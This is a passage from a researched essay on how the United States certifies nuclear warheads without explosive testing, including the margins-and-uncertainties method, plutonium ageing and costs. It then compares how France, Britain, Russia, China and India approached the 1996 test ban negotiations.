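Every row leaves something out, as the Energy Department acknowledged from the start. In a February 1995 budget document, it explained that laboratory experiments could examine individual aspects of the second stage, but only an underground test could produce the full range of conditions at once. Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues (1995) quoted the passage in *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime* on behalf of two disarmament groups, which opposed the programme because they thought the same facilities would preserve the ability to design new weapons.

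Designers use computer codes to calculate what they can't measure without a nuclear explosion. A designer divides a model of the warhead into small cells, and the code calculates how pressure, temperature and radiation change in each cell from one instant to the next. The designer then uses the same code to simulate a weapon that the United States exploded decades ago and compares the calculated yield with the measured one. If the two agree, the designer has some reason to trust the code on a W76 warhead that has aged or has new parts.

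### Comparing margin with uncertainty

From 2001 the laboratories developed a common method, the quantification of margins and uncertainties, for turning all this into a judgement. GAO reported that by 2006 NNSA had endorsed it as its principal method for certifying warheads without tests.

Eardley and colleagues explain the idea with a petrol engine. A spark needs a certain minimum energy to light the fuel. Well above that minimum, the fuel burns equally well however strong the spark is. The engineer therefore wants to know how far the normal spark exceeds the minimum, and how far a spark could fall short of normal. In a warhead, the primary acts as the spark and the second stage as the fuel.

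The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, from a 2009 study that Congress requested, gives the calculation. The performance margin is *M = V − T*, where *V* is the best estimate of the primary's lowest yield and *T* is the best estimate of the lowest yield that the second stage needs. The real yield might be lower than *V* by an amount *U₁*, and the real requirement might be higher than *T* by an amount *U₂*, so the total uncertainty is *U = U₁ + U₂*. If *M* is larger than *U*, the primary still yields enough even if both estimates are off by these amounts. The laboratories express this as the ratio *M/U*, which has to be above one.

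The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units of yield, and describe no real warhead.

| Invented case | Lowest expected yield | Lowest yield needed | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead as built | 30 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| After ageing | 25 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| After ageing, with a remade part | 25 | 20 | 5 | 8 | 0.63 |
| After repairs and new experiments | 29 | 20 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |

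In the first row the director has little to worry about, because the errors would have to be two and a half times larger than anyone thinks credible to use up the margin. Ageing then halves the margin. The warhead still passes, but with only one unit to spare, and the director would want to know how fast the margin is shrinking. The National Research Council thought the ratio was most useful for tracking such changes over the years.

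In the third row, a factory has remade a part by a different process, and nobody is sure how the new part behaves when it implodes. The best estimate of the yield has not changed and still exceeds the requirement by five units, but the yield could now credibly fall short. The director can therefore no longer certify the warhead with confidence, even though it may meet the requirement.

The director can improve either number without a test. To raise the margin, engineers can make the changes to the boost gas that JASON suggested in 1995. To reduce the uncertainty, they can X-ray a mock implosion with the remade part, measure the part's properties in Nevada, or go back to the old manufacturing process if they still can. In the last row, these steps recover four units of margin and remove three of uncertainty. Engineers could in principle also replace an old pit with a new one, though the United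 States has made few since 1989. Eardley and colleagues warn that a change that raises the margin can also add uncertainty.

If none of this works, the director has to report that confidence has gone, and the question passes to the president. The method does not determine when that point comes. A ratio of 1.25 is acceptable only if the uncertainty covers everything that could go wrong. If the error in the margin follows a bell curve and the stated uncertainty is two standard deviations, a ratio of 1.25 leaves a chance of about 0.6 percent that the true margin is below zero. If the stated uncertainty is one standard deviation, the chance is about 11 percent. In 2009 the laboratories had no common rule for how many standard deviations the stated uncertainty represented. They tried to choose uncertainties wide enough to cover every credible value, and they wanted ratios well above one because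 they knew they might have missed something.

The kind of uncertainty also matters. The National Research Council compares two imaginary arsenals in which each warhead has a 90 percent chance of working. In the first, careless manufacturing has made a tenth of the warheads duds, so firing two at the same target raises the chance of success to 99 percent. In the second, every warhead is the same, and there is a 10 percent chance that scientists have a property of the material wrong and all of them will fail, so firing a second warhead does not help. Gaps in physical knowledge produce the second kind of risk, and the laboratories can no longer close those gaps with a test.

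The laboratories also applied the method incompletely. In the 2007 annual assessment, they used it explicitly for only one performance measure per warhead, the one they assumed mattered most, according to the National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*. The panel wanted the laboratories to quantify margins and uncertainties for every critical step. It still called the method sound, and its criticisms don't suggest that it thought the weapons were unreliable.

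### What the programme has delivered

The clearest progress is in computing. When the programme began, its planners estimated that they would need machines about 10,000 times as powerful as the fastest then in existence and a million times as powerful as those the laboratories used every day. The laboratories had a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second in 1996, and they reached 100 trillion in 2005 and about 25,000 trillion in 2012. El Capitan, which Livermore installed in 2024, exceeds a million trillion, at least a million times the 1996 figure.

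A millionfold increase in computer speed lets designers make the cells in a three-dimensional model only about 32 times narrower. Halving the width of the cells makes eight times as many of them, and the computer usually has to take time steps half as long, so the calculation becomes about 16 times as large. The gain in detail is smaller if designers use some of the speed to model the physics better.

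Fusion took much longer than the planners of the 1990s had hoped. NIF first achieved ignition in December 2022, when a capsule released 3.15 megajoules after the lasers delivered 2.05 (heise online, *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*). The lasers consume far more electricity than that. The record rose to 5.2 megajoules in February 2024 and then to 8.6 on 7 April 2025, when the lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). By mid-2026 the laboratory counted 11 ignition results on its page *Expanding the Fusion Frontier*.

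The record shot released about as much energy as four and a half pounds of TNT, slightly more than the four-pound limit for the hydronuclear tests that Clinton gave up in 1995. It is still lawful on the American reading of the treaty, which permits laser fusion. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the shots add to confidence in warheads. Brunton (2026), who directs the facility, reports in *National Ignition Facility Update* that NIF has completed its first experiment to use fusion yield for modernising the stockpile, and that damage to its optics has forced a temporary limit on laser energy. An upgrade would raise the peak laser energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules, and Evangelista (2026), in *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*, gives the hoped-for yield as 30 megajoules or more.

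#### Plutonium ageing

The programme's most important scientific question was whether plutonium would deteriorate with age. Plutonium atoms decay, and each decay knocks neighbouring atoms out of place. The metal partly repairs this damage by itself, but nobody knew in 1995 how much would build up over 50 or 100 years. The question is pressing because the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made American pits, closed in 1989. Los Alamos made 31 pits for another submarine warhead, the W88, between 2007 and 2011, but nearly every other pit in the stockpile dates from the Cold War.

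Researchers compared old plutonium with new plutonium and with samples they had made age faster by adding a fast-decaying isotope. In 2006 JASON concluded that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that in 2019 JASON wrote a two-page assessment urging the government to resume making pits "expeditiously", and that NNSA used it to help justify a plan for 80 new pits a year.

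JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) partly settles the matter. Tests before 2010 had shown no loss of the properties that matter to a weapon. Later tests found some effects, both in plutonium of the stockpile's age and in artificially aged samples. The changes are gradual and "do not call into question present weapons performance". NNSA has withheld the full report, and the published summary gives no new lifetime estimate to compare with the 2006 figure of 100 years. JASON expects updated assessments for each warhead by 2030, but the new equipment for subcritical experiments is late, and JASON wants those experiments under way by 2035 at the latest.

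The finding is still a success for the programme. The laboratories identified a way every primary might fail, and over two decades they showed that the process was slow. Under the old system, a designer might have tested a warhead with an old pit and had an answer within months, but only for one warhead at one age. The laboratory work is meant to predict how all the warheads will change as they age.

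#### Faults and repairs

There is much less public evidence about ordinary faults. Writing to celebrate the programme's twentieth anniversary, the Department of Energy credited it with resolving "many stockpile issues" but gave no count. One documented case is the W76, whose rebuilt version needed a material code-named Fogbank that the government had stopped making years earlier. Congressional auditors found in 2009 that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the people who knew it had left. When workers produced Fogbank again, it did not perform as well as the old material. Los Alamos eventually found that the original process had relied on an impurity that nobody at the time had known was important, and that a modern purification step removed it.

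NNSA solved the problem, but late and at considerable expense, and the episode weakens Garwin's 1995 case for simply rebuilding weapons to their original specification. Ten years later he contributed to the review by Eardley and colleagues, which found that the government evidently could not remake the stockpile to its old specifications, for environmental and other reasons. Because new parts differ from old ones, someone has to calculate whether the differences matter, so the simulations are harder to do without than Garwin had thought.

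#### Cost

In 1997 the Arms Control Association put the cost of stewardship at about $4.5 billion a year. Congress provided $19.3 billion for NNSA's weapons account in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*. The request for fiscal year 2027 is $27.4 billion, according to its *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the request is about three times the 1997 figure in real terms.

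Most of this growth comes from costs other than replacing nuclear tests. The account also pays for new factories and five warhead programmes, which cost between $100 million and $28 billion each. The planned pit plant in South Carolina is provisionally estimated at $25 billion. Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, told a House committee in April that the agency would no longer be "solely" a scientific stewardship organisation and would concentrate on producing weapons. The 1995 substitute for testing only had to keep old warheads working, but NNSA now wants to use the same tools to support new ones, which is harder.

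The scientific facilities also need more money just to maintain their current capabilities. NIF is nearly 20 years old, and Sandia's Z machine, which produces intense X-rays from pulses of electricity, is nearly 30. GAO found that both need refurbishment to reduce the risk of catastrophic failure. NNSA's plan lists 46 investments in scientific facilities over 20 years, most without a firm cost. In a 2012 study, the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the United States could maintain its weapons without tests for the foreseeable future, as long as it kept funding the resources needed to do so.

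### What the codes cannot establish

A simulation can reproduce an old test for the wrong reasons. Weapons codes contain adjustable numbers, called knobs, that stand in for physics the codes cannot calculate. Designers set the knobs to reasonable values that best fit a chosen set of past results. The simulation then matches those tests partly because designers tuned it to match them, so the match does not guarantee that it will be right about a warhead with a 50-year-old pit and remade parts.

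The National Research Council listed several sources of error. The codes omitted some physical processes, treated others crudely, and might have missed important ones that nobody had recognised. The properties of materials were uncertain. Even the best computers of 2009 could not combine the best available physics with cells small enough that shrinking them further would not change the answer. Faster machines have probably eased this last problem, but they cannot supply missing physics. The panel also pointed out that one kind of error can be mistaken for another. If designers do not measure the error from coarse cells, they may blame the physics and spend years correcting the wrong thing.

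Comparing a model with an experiment is the only way to learn how far the model is from reality, and the result holds only for that experiment. The panel knew of no clear way to calculate how much a new problem differs from the old ones, or whether the code will be about as accurate on it, so designers have to judge. The tests the United States ran before 1992 set the range over which they can judge with confidence.

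### What a newcomer would lack

Records of past explosive tests are therefore part of what replaces new ones. GAO lists experiments that draw on historical underground test data among the programme's main scientific activities. A National Research Council panel thought the laboratories could in principle certify a proposed new warhead without exploding it, if the design was close enough to ones they had tested (*Evaluation of QMU Methodology*). It asked them to find a way to measure that closeness. A country with no test records could not use this approach because it would have no tested designs for comparison.

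Such a country could buy fast computers and build X-ray machines and lasers. It could measure plutonium in subcritical experiments as well as anyone. But it would have no measured yield from a boosted primary to calibrate its simulations against, and so no good way to find out whether the pieces worked together. This is an inference from how the American method works, since no country has openly tried to certify an advanced warhead this way. The inference does not apply to a simple fission bomb.

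The established powers have a real but limited advantage. Eardley and colleagues judged even the American test record too thin for confident statistics on any particular function of any particular weapon type, and they thought resumed testing could not add enough data. Many of the old tests measured little more than the yields of the two stages, because the designers cared more about whether a device worked than why. In the 2026 plutonium review, JASON similarly warns that some statistical analyses of historical data are "difficult, and risky", especially where the original tests were not designed to find the effect in question, and it wants outside reviewers to check such analyses.

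### The people who remember testing

Much of the method depends on designers' judgement, and few of the designers who learned from tests are left. One who was 30 at the last American test, in September 1992, is 64 in 2026.

Designers' judgement was good when they had tests to learn from. Eardley and colleagues estimated from informal conversations that about 24 American tests had surprised the experts, either because the yield was not the expected one or because a device produced a nuclear yield when it should not have. That was about 2 percent of the nearly 1,200 tests they counted. (The official total is somewhat lower, but this barely changes the percentage.) Those designers soon learned whether their predictions were right, and the judgement of successors who have never had a full-scale prediction checked may be less reliable.

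In the mid-1990s, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American laboratories to study tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Designers told them that the codes were only approximations, and that a newcomer needed years of work beside experienced colleagues to learn when to trust them. The Soviet Union and Britain had detailed information from the American project, but both still had to redo much of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a generation passed without designing or testing weapons, the skill could fade, and that nuclear weapons could to some degree be "uninvented".

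The designers may have overstated the value of testing in the interviews, because the government was taking it away from them at the time. The historical evidence does not have this weakness, and Fogbank fits the argument closely. Even the people who had left could not have supplied the missing knowledge, since none of them had known about the impurity. A factory can discover such a loss when its product fails an inspection, but a loss of design judgement would be harder to notice, because without a test it is hard to tell whether a confident prediction is wrong.

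By 2004 some senior designers thought their younger colleagues were relying on simulation and losing touch with the test records. Eardley and colleagues recommended a searchable database of tests that had failed or gone unexpectedly, which new designers would study in training. Experiments also keep designers in the habit of checking their predictions against reality, though on part of the weapon rather than the whole. Before a mock implosion or a subcritical shot, they predict what the instruments will record, and they soon learn whether they were right.

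NNSA does not have a reliable estimate of what it would cost to keep enough skilled people. Its contractors estimated that the extra scientific staff would cost $1.2 billion a year for 20 years, more than the agency had expected to spend on additional staff, equipment and facilities combined. Officials doubted the figures, partly because the laboratories had interpreted the question differently, and left them out of the plan. In July 2026, GAO recommended that NNSA do the analysis properly, and the agency has outlined steps to do so.

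## What the other nuclear powers had when they accepted the ban

All five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT signed the test ban on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. Apart from the United States, only France had a programme comparable to stockpile stewardship, and it had built little of the equipment. Britain had plans and a close partnership with the American laboratories. Russia's weapons complex was falling apart, and China's simulation was the least developed of the five. These cases are evidence against the idea that a country will give up testing only once it has a good replacement.

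The test totals below come from *Summing Up*, a guide to the treaty by the physicist Hafemeister for people debating its ratification. The limits each country wanted come from Johnson, who reported on the talks from Geneva for British disarmament groups and had earlier coordinated Greenpeace's campaign for a test ban. The five powers discussed these limits in private, so her figures are based on leaks.

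| Country | Tests | Last test | Replacement for tests in 1996 | Largest test it wanted to keep | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 | Stewardship, funded since 1993 | 4 pounds | No |
| Russia | 715 (all Soviet) | October 1990 | A pledge to maintain its weapons without tests | 10 tons | 2000, revoked 2023 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | Simulation programme, just starting | 100 to 300 tons | 1998 |
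| Britain | 45 | November 1991 | Early work on alternatives to tests | About 100 pounds | 1998 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | Least developed of the five | Perhaps 500 tons, plus civil explosions | No |

Except for Britain, which tested at the American site in Nevada, countries that had carried out fewer tests wanted the ban to allow larger ones. China's figure is the least certain, because its diplomats refused to name a number and 500 tons is what other delegations thought it would favour. Still, this is the order one would expect if governments that had tested less thought they had more left to learn.

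### France tests its replacement first

The French atomic energy commission (CEA), which designs France's warheads, began preparing for limits on testing in 1991, a year before France stopped testing, according to its official history, *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016). Like American stewardship, the plan combined better physics, faster computers and laboratory experiments. It also called for "robust" warheads, whose performance would change little if a part was made slightly differently or if scientists had some of the physics wrong. CEA regarded the results of its past nuclear tests as irreplaceable.

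President François Mitterrand suspended French tests on 8 April 1992, sooner than CEA had expected. The Greens, who wanted a test ban, had won almost 15 percent of the vote in regional elections the month before. Johnson suspects that Mitterrand expected the United States and Britain to keep testing, so that France could take credit for stopping and resume when it was ready. The American moratorium that October upset this plan. In May 1994 Mitterrand told an audience of politicians, officers and industrialists that France would have to use simulation to develop the weapons it needed for about 2010.

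Roger Baleras, who ran CEA's military branch, wanted to test the robust design in real explosions first. He got his chance when Jacques Chirac became president in May 1995. On 13 June Chirac announced up to eight tests, to run from September to the following May. He said they were vital to the French deterrent because they would make computer simulation possible, according to The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits*. CEA planned to use the tests to confirm the robust design and to carry out physics experiments with many instruments.

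President Bush had argued in 1993 that 15 tests were too few to make American predictions good enough, yet France managed with six. The two positions are compatible if the countries had different aims. Earlier French warheads were highly optimised, and learning to predict how such a design will age probably takes more explosions than confirming that a more forgiving design works.

An analyst, van Moyland, told The Independent that the French military might also be testing two new warheads, one for submarines and one for an air-launched missile. CEA later designed and certified a new warhead for each of these roles. It presumably used the robust design for both, so confirming the principle and developing the new weapons would have been largely the same work.

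The tests were very unpopular abroad. Shoppers in several countries boycotted French goods, and television news showed people pouring French wine down drains. France stopped after the sixth explosion, the most powerful of the series, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France Ends Nuclear Tests, to Press for Ban*. Chirac announced the permanent end of testing on 29 January 1996. Strategic analysts told The Moscow Times that the political damage almost certainly outweighed the military gain. Even if they were right, that does not tell us whether France would have signed the ban without the tests.

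CEA's *30 years for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026), a set of official exhibition panels, describes France as a "maximalist" that campaigned for zero. It leaves out the first year and a half of the talks, when, according to Johnson, France wanted an allowance of 100 to 300 tons and joined Britain in asking for tests in "exceptional circumstances", perhaps one every five or ten years. France also resisted an early draft of the treaty because it wanted no major decisions before its 1995 presidential election. It backed zero on 10 August 1995, the day before Clinton did. By then Chirac had authorized up to eight large explosions, and the first was weeks away.

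When France signed the test ban, it had a tested design, recent data and a plan, but most of its laboratory equipment came later. Airix, an X-ray machine for photographing mock implosions, began operating at the end of 1999, and a better machine, Epure, replaced it in 2014. The Laser Mégajoule, which has 176 beams and does a similar job to the American NIF, also opened in 2014. A computer installed in 2010 gave CEA 20,000 times the computing power it had in 1996.

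France showed unusual confidence in that plan. It dismantled its Pacific test site by 1998, and CEA notes that no other nuclear power has done the same. The United States, by contrast, made staying ready to test again a condition of joining the treaty. But France closed its site only after getting the results it wanted there.

### Britain has nowhere to test

Britain had depended on the Nevada site since 1962, so the law that stopped American tests in October 1992 stopped British ones too. Engineers had already placed a British device in a shaft in Nevada, and the British government planned at least two more tests. British officials lobbied Washington to end the moratorium, working closely with allies in the Pentagon and the American laboratories. They failed, and Britain had to finish the warhead for its Trident submarines without the planned tests.

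In Geneva, Britain and France had a reasonable argument for occasional safety tests. The United States and Russia had many kinds of warhead and could retire one that gave trouble, but a country with a small arsenal could not. Hafemeister gives about 260 British and 449 French warheads in 1996, against some 17,000 American and 20,000 Russian ones. Variety could therefore partly replace testing, much as Bruce Tarter of Livermore argued when he recommended two warhead types for each delivery system. China, Russia and the United States opposed allowing safety tests. Nobody could verify that a country wasn't also using them to improve its designs.

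The British government did not seem sure that it needed safety tests. In June 1994 the defence procurement minister, Jonathan Aitken, said that Britain now aimed to "use and develop alternative technologies". When people took this as a change of policy, Michael Weston, the British ambassador in Geneva, denied that it was one. One explanation Johnson considers is that officials had already decided to do without safety tests and kept the demand for them as a bargaining chip, or to help France delay. Weston withdrew the demand on 6 April 1995, at the last session before the conference that extended the NPT.

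Washington told London about the zero-yield decision just before Clinton announced it, which infuriated officials at the Ministry of Defence. Weston accepted a zero-yield ban in September 1995 on the same kind of conditions as the Americans, including that Britain would keep its stockpile and its design skills. Britain and France both ratified the ban in 1998. Britain later arranged to share Epure with the French under a 2010 treaty.

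Britain accepted the ban without a final series of tests and before it had much new equipment. This is weak evidence that a country can do without either, because Britain could not test without American permission and so would have gained very little by refusing the treaty.

### Russia signs as its weapons complex decays

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990, and Russia has never announced a test of its own. Boris Yeltsin's commitment to the moratorium was shaky at first. A leaked memo from February 1992 showed that he was willing to resume testing at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya, but he backed down after campaigners publicised it.

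Hafemeister wrote that Russia's nuclear infrastructure had collapsed and that only the United States was still vigorously maintaining its own. Russia's acceptance of the ban is therefore hard to explain if a good simulation programme was necessary. Russia did have the records of 715 tests and more warheads than any other country, and Richard Garwin had expected it to maintain those warheads by rebuilding them, without an American-style programme. Russia was also short of money and had something to gain from a treaty that stopped everyone from testing, since the United States could more easily afford a new round of tests. Johnson suggests a weaker version of this argument, that the other powers accepted a freeze in America's favour because economics had largely settled the military balance anyway.

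In the talks, Russia wanted to reuse the wording of the 1963 treaty, which lists the places where tests are illegal, and add "underground" to the list. Some delegates suspected this would leave room for very small explosions inside reinforced buildings. The zero-yield decision of August 1995 angered the Russians. In October Yeltsin stood beside Clinton, nodding and smiling, as Clinton announced that they both supported a zero-yield ban, but Yeltsin's ambassador did not formally accept it until 14 May 1996.

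The ambassador, Grigori Berdennikov, attached a list that closely followed Clinton's six safeguards, including a programme to maintain Russian weapons without explosions. Given the state of Russia's laboratories, the list is better evidence that Moscow wanted the same rights as Washington than that it had an equivalent replacement for testing.

Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty in November 2023 to match the United States, and it did not claim that its warheads had become unreliable. It remains a signatory. Hafemeister argued in the 1990s that a state that signs a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect. On that view, Russia still has the same obligation as the United States and China. The Russian case suggests that a country may care less about how good its own substitute for testing is than about whether its rival has accepted the same limits.

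### China tests until the last session

China had carried out about one test for every 23 American ones, and it had the most to lose from a ban. Hafemeister counted 395 Chinese warheads in 1996 but classed only 19 as strategic. He thought the treaty would keep China from getting an advanced missile that could carry several warheads to different targets. Such missiles need compact warheads, which are hard to develop without tests.

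China carried out about two tests a year while the talks went on. On 5 October 1993 VERTIC, a small British research group, detected one with satellite images and seismic data and published the details within hours. Beijing first suggested that it was an earthquake, then admitted the test and for the first time promised a treaty "no later than 1996". Its diplomats later insisted that this also meant no earlier. China tested again on 15 May 1995, four days after the NPT conference had agreed on "utmost restraint". Its last announced test was on 29 July 1996, the day the negotiators reconvened in Geneva for their final session. (American officials later accused both China and Russia of secret small tests.)

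In the talks, China was stricter than the others in wanting to ban any weapon test that released nuclear energy. It objected to loopholes that more advanced countries could use to improve their weapons. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who chaired the talks in 1994, similarly complained that advanced countries outgrow a weapon or an activity and then negotiate a treaty to ban it for everyone else.

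China also held out until June 1996 for the right to carry out civil nuclear explosions, a demand that most delegates had expected it to trade for something else. Its other main demand was for stricter voting rules on inspections, because it feared that the United States and its allies could vote through an inspection of a Chinese site whatever the evidence. It wanted approval to require a two-thirds majority on the treaty's 51-member council and settled for 30 votes. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), from the group that Johnson co-founded, calls this a "make or break issue" for Beijing. The Americans gave way because they did not want to lose China's signature.

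There are several explanations for why China signed, and none of them depends on a Chinese simulation programme.

The simplest explanation is that China's scientists had finished the work they needed to do. Johnson writes that the Chinese military pressed for September 1996 as the earliest possible date, and the last test fits that timetable. China has since deployed missiles with several warheads, so its final tests may have given it a small enough design. The timing alone cannot show that the scientists had finished, because a country under pressure to stop would also fit in as many tests as it could before the deadline.

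China may also have wanted to restrain other countries, including India, its neighbour and rival. Johnson thinks all five powers hoped to cap the Indian and Pakistani programmes and make it harder for other states to acquire nuclear weapons. According to the Acronym Institute, China, Britain and Russia all insisted that the treaty should not take effect until India, Pakistan and Israel had joined. This also made signing less risky for China, which would not be fully bound while India stayed out. India's refusal to sign has kept the condition unmet, and China has still not ratified.

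Reputation probably mattered as well. VERTIC's discovery had embarrassed Beijing, and by 1996 refusing the ban would have grouped China with India. Arnett, in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, calls China's acceptance a watershed in its arms control policy. He also points out that new missiles and aircraft had become more important than new warheads, so the ban would have constrained China less than its short test record suggests.

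Zero yield may even have suited China better than a small allowance. Under a 500-ton limit, the Americans could have combined small tests with far better computers and a much longer record of full-scale explosions. A zero-yield ban ended testing for both countries. This fits what Chinese diplomats said about loopholes, though they also had a tactical reason to say it, because it won them sympathy from non-nuclear states.

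### Whether a replacement was necessary

Russia and China signed without anything to match stockpile stewardship, so a strong simulation programme was not a general condition for accepting the ban. Ratification does not correlate with the strength of a country's programme either. The United States, with the best programme, and China, with the weakest, have not ratified, while France, Britain and Russia all ratified.

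But the five decisions were connected. Russia and China accepted a zero-yield ban only after the United States and France had, and Britain could hardly have refused alone. If Clinton needed stewardship to accept the ban, then the other governments' acceptance also depended partly on the American programme, whatever their own laboratories could do.

The comparison is also a poor guide to American politics, because Clinton needed the Senate's consent, whereas a French president could order tests and end them on his own authority. Yet weapons scientists in both countries got something they wanted before the ban. The American laboratories got the money that Albert Narath of Sandia asked for in 1993, and Baleras got test explosions in France in 1995. Both governments seem to have found it easier to stop testing after making these concessions.

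Finishing a test series also helped make the ban acceptable, most clearly in France. But France wanted its last tests to make its simulations trustworthy, so the series was a first step in replacing tests with simulation, not an alternative to it. China had much less simulation to fall back on, and its final tests may have been the main reason it could tolerate signing. But a final series was not necessary either. Russia signed almost six years after the last Soviet test, Britain signed almost five years after its own, and the United States gave up the 15 tests that its law had allowed.

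France and China, the two countries that kept testing, had conducted far fewer tests than the United States and the Soviet Union, which together conducted 85 percent of all tests. Britain had conducted as few as China, but it had American partners. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, though they fit the idea that a large number of past tests can make up for a weak laboratory programme, and that a country with few past tests will try to conduct more before a ban takes effect.

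Most of the five also had the warheads they wanted by 1996. The American military was not asking for new designs, Britain had settled on its Trident warhead, and France had tested its robust warhead. Russia had thousands more weapons than it could afford to maintain. China may have been an exception, because the ban would have kept it from developing compact warheads unless its last tests had already produced one. A government content with its existing warheads could accept the ban with a modest or even poor laboratory programme.

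## India's refusal and its 1998 tests

On 2 April 1954 Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, told parliament that he wanted a "standstill agreement" to halt nuclear tests while governments worked towards getting rid of the weapons. A month earlier an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific had exposed a Japanese fishing boat to radiation. Indian governments kept asking for a test ban for the next 40 years. But in 1996 India vetoed the treaty, and in May 1998 it announced five nuclear tests of its own.

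Stockpile stewardship had helped Clinton win over his weapons laboratories. Indian diplomats saw the programme as a way for the United States to keep improving its weapons after everyone else had stopped, and gave this as one reason for refusing to sign.

### How India's demands grew

India joined the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. Arundhati Ghose, in *Negotiating the CTBT*, explained that Indian officials had hoped it would be a first step towards reversing the arms race. Instead, the nuclear powers tested more often underground, which made India wary of partial measures. Ghose led the Indian delegation in Geneva in 1996, so her article is partly a defence of her own work. India also stayed out of the NPT, because it allowed only five countries to have nuclear weapons. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful, and it did not test again until 1998.

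When the test ban talks began in 1994, India's demands were fairly modest. The most detailed account is Mistry's *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998), a University of Illinois study funded by the American Energy Department. India wanted a zero-yield treaty with no exceptions or end date. Unlike Indonesia, Iran and Nigeria, it did not ask for a ban on subcritical experiments. It also wanted the treaty to take effect only after certain "key" countries had ratified it, and Mistry thinks India expected to be one of them.

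By the summer of 1996 the nuclear powers had accepted a zero-yield test ban without exceptions, and the United States had dropped its demand for a right to withdraw after ten years, but by then India was asking for more.

The change began in May 1995, when the members of the NPT extended it indefinitely without setting a date for disarmament. Indian analysts had expected a shorter extension and were shocked at how easily the indefinite one passed. China tested a few days later, and France announced its own series of tests in June. An Indian newspaper editorial said that the Chinese test showed the hypocrisy of the nuclear powers.

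That June, India proposed a wider ban, covering any release of nuclear energy caused by assembling or compressing fissile or fusion material, whether with chemical explosives or by other means. On a plain reading, this would have outlawed laser fusion and also subcritical experiments, in which some atoms split when explosives compress plutonium. Computer simulation would have remained legal because it releases no nuclear energy.

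In January 1996, Ghose submitted three papers that linked the treaty to a disarmament timetable and to a ban on improving weapons. India argued that the 1963 treaty had driven testing underground and that this one should not drive it into laboratories. According to Outlook India, a news magazine, India also wanted negotiators to delete the word "explosion" from the treaty's central obligation. In the magazine's view, the deletion would also have banned computer simulation.

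Nobody could have verified such a ban. Mistry points out that inspectors would have had to watch laboratories and possible test sites round the clock, which most governments would never have allowed. India had called for a verifiable treaty in 1993, but by March 1996 it argued that the limits of monitoring technology should not limit what the treaty banned. A government that cheated would probably not have been caught, so although a rule that cannot be fully enforced can have some value as a statement of principle, the nuclear powers could dismiss this one without discussing whether their laboratories would improve their weapons.

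### The demand for a disarmament timetable

The foreign minister, Inder Gujral, set out India's case to parliament on 15 July 1996, in a statement recorded in the Parliament of India's *Discussion Under Rule 193*. He said the treaty should leave no loopholes for nuclear powers to refine their arsenals "at their test sites and laboratories", and should commit those powers to negotiations on eliminating nuclear weapons within a fixed period. He accepted that the negotiations would take place separately and said India would bargain over the length of the period, but he wanted the test ban to include a commitment to start them.

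A few weeks later, India's ambassador to the United Nations, Prakash Shah, described an even smaller request. He said India had asked only for a commitment in the preamble, the treaty's introductory statement of aims, and had not specified a date (United Nations, *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India*, 1996).

American officials thought that even this demand would wreck the treaty. In January, John Holum, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained of people who would sacrifice the test ban "on the altar of" a disarmament timetable, according to Outlook India's *India Spells Out Its Terms*. He did not name India, but the magazine was sure he meant it. The Acronym Institute reports that the Western nuclear powers barely discussed India's demand because they thought India was preparing to refuse to sign.

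The chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, produced a draft on 28 May. Its preamble said that an end to explosions would constrain the development and improvement of nuclear weapons. Thirteen developing countries asked on 27 June for a stronger statement that the treaty should end such work. The United States, Britain and France refused. All three planned to keep their laboratories working, and the stronger wording would have let critics argue that the laboratories' work broke the spirit of the treaty.

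| Issue | What India proposed | What the treaty contains |
|---|---|---|
| What the ban covers | Any release of nuclear energy from compressing weapon material | Nuclear explosions only |
| Disarmament | A commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed period | A preamble with no period |
| Reviews | Later conferences check progress towards the aims in the preamble | The same |
| Taking effect | Any 65 states ratify | 44 named states ratify, including India |

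On 20 June Ghose announced that India could not sign the treaty in its existing form. She repeated the complaints about disarmament and scope and added a new one about national security. She said that countries around India, by which she meant China and Pakistan, were continuing their weapons programmes openly or in secret, and that India would not accept limits on its own capability while others kept their weapons. Only three months earlier, an Indian official had told the same conference that India did not consider nuclear weapons essential to its security.

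Other states shared India's complaint about the treaty's scope. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) reports that Iran joined India that day in warning that the treaty no longer seemed comprehensive. After the final vote, Shah and Ghose claimed in the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996) that almost every non-aligned speaker had objected that the treaty did not ban non-explosive testing. They were overstating their support, because most of those countries signed the treaty anyway. Still, the complaint was common among states without nuclear weapons, and India had not made it up as an excuse.

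### The 44-state rule and the veto

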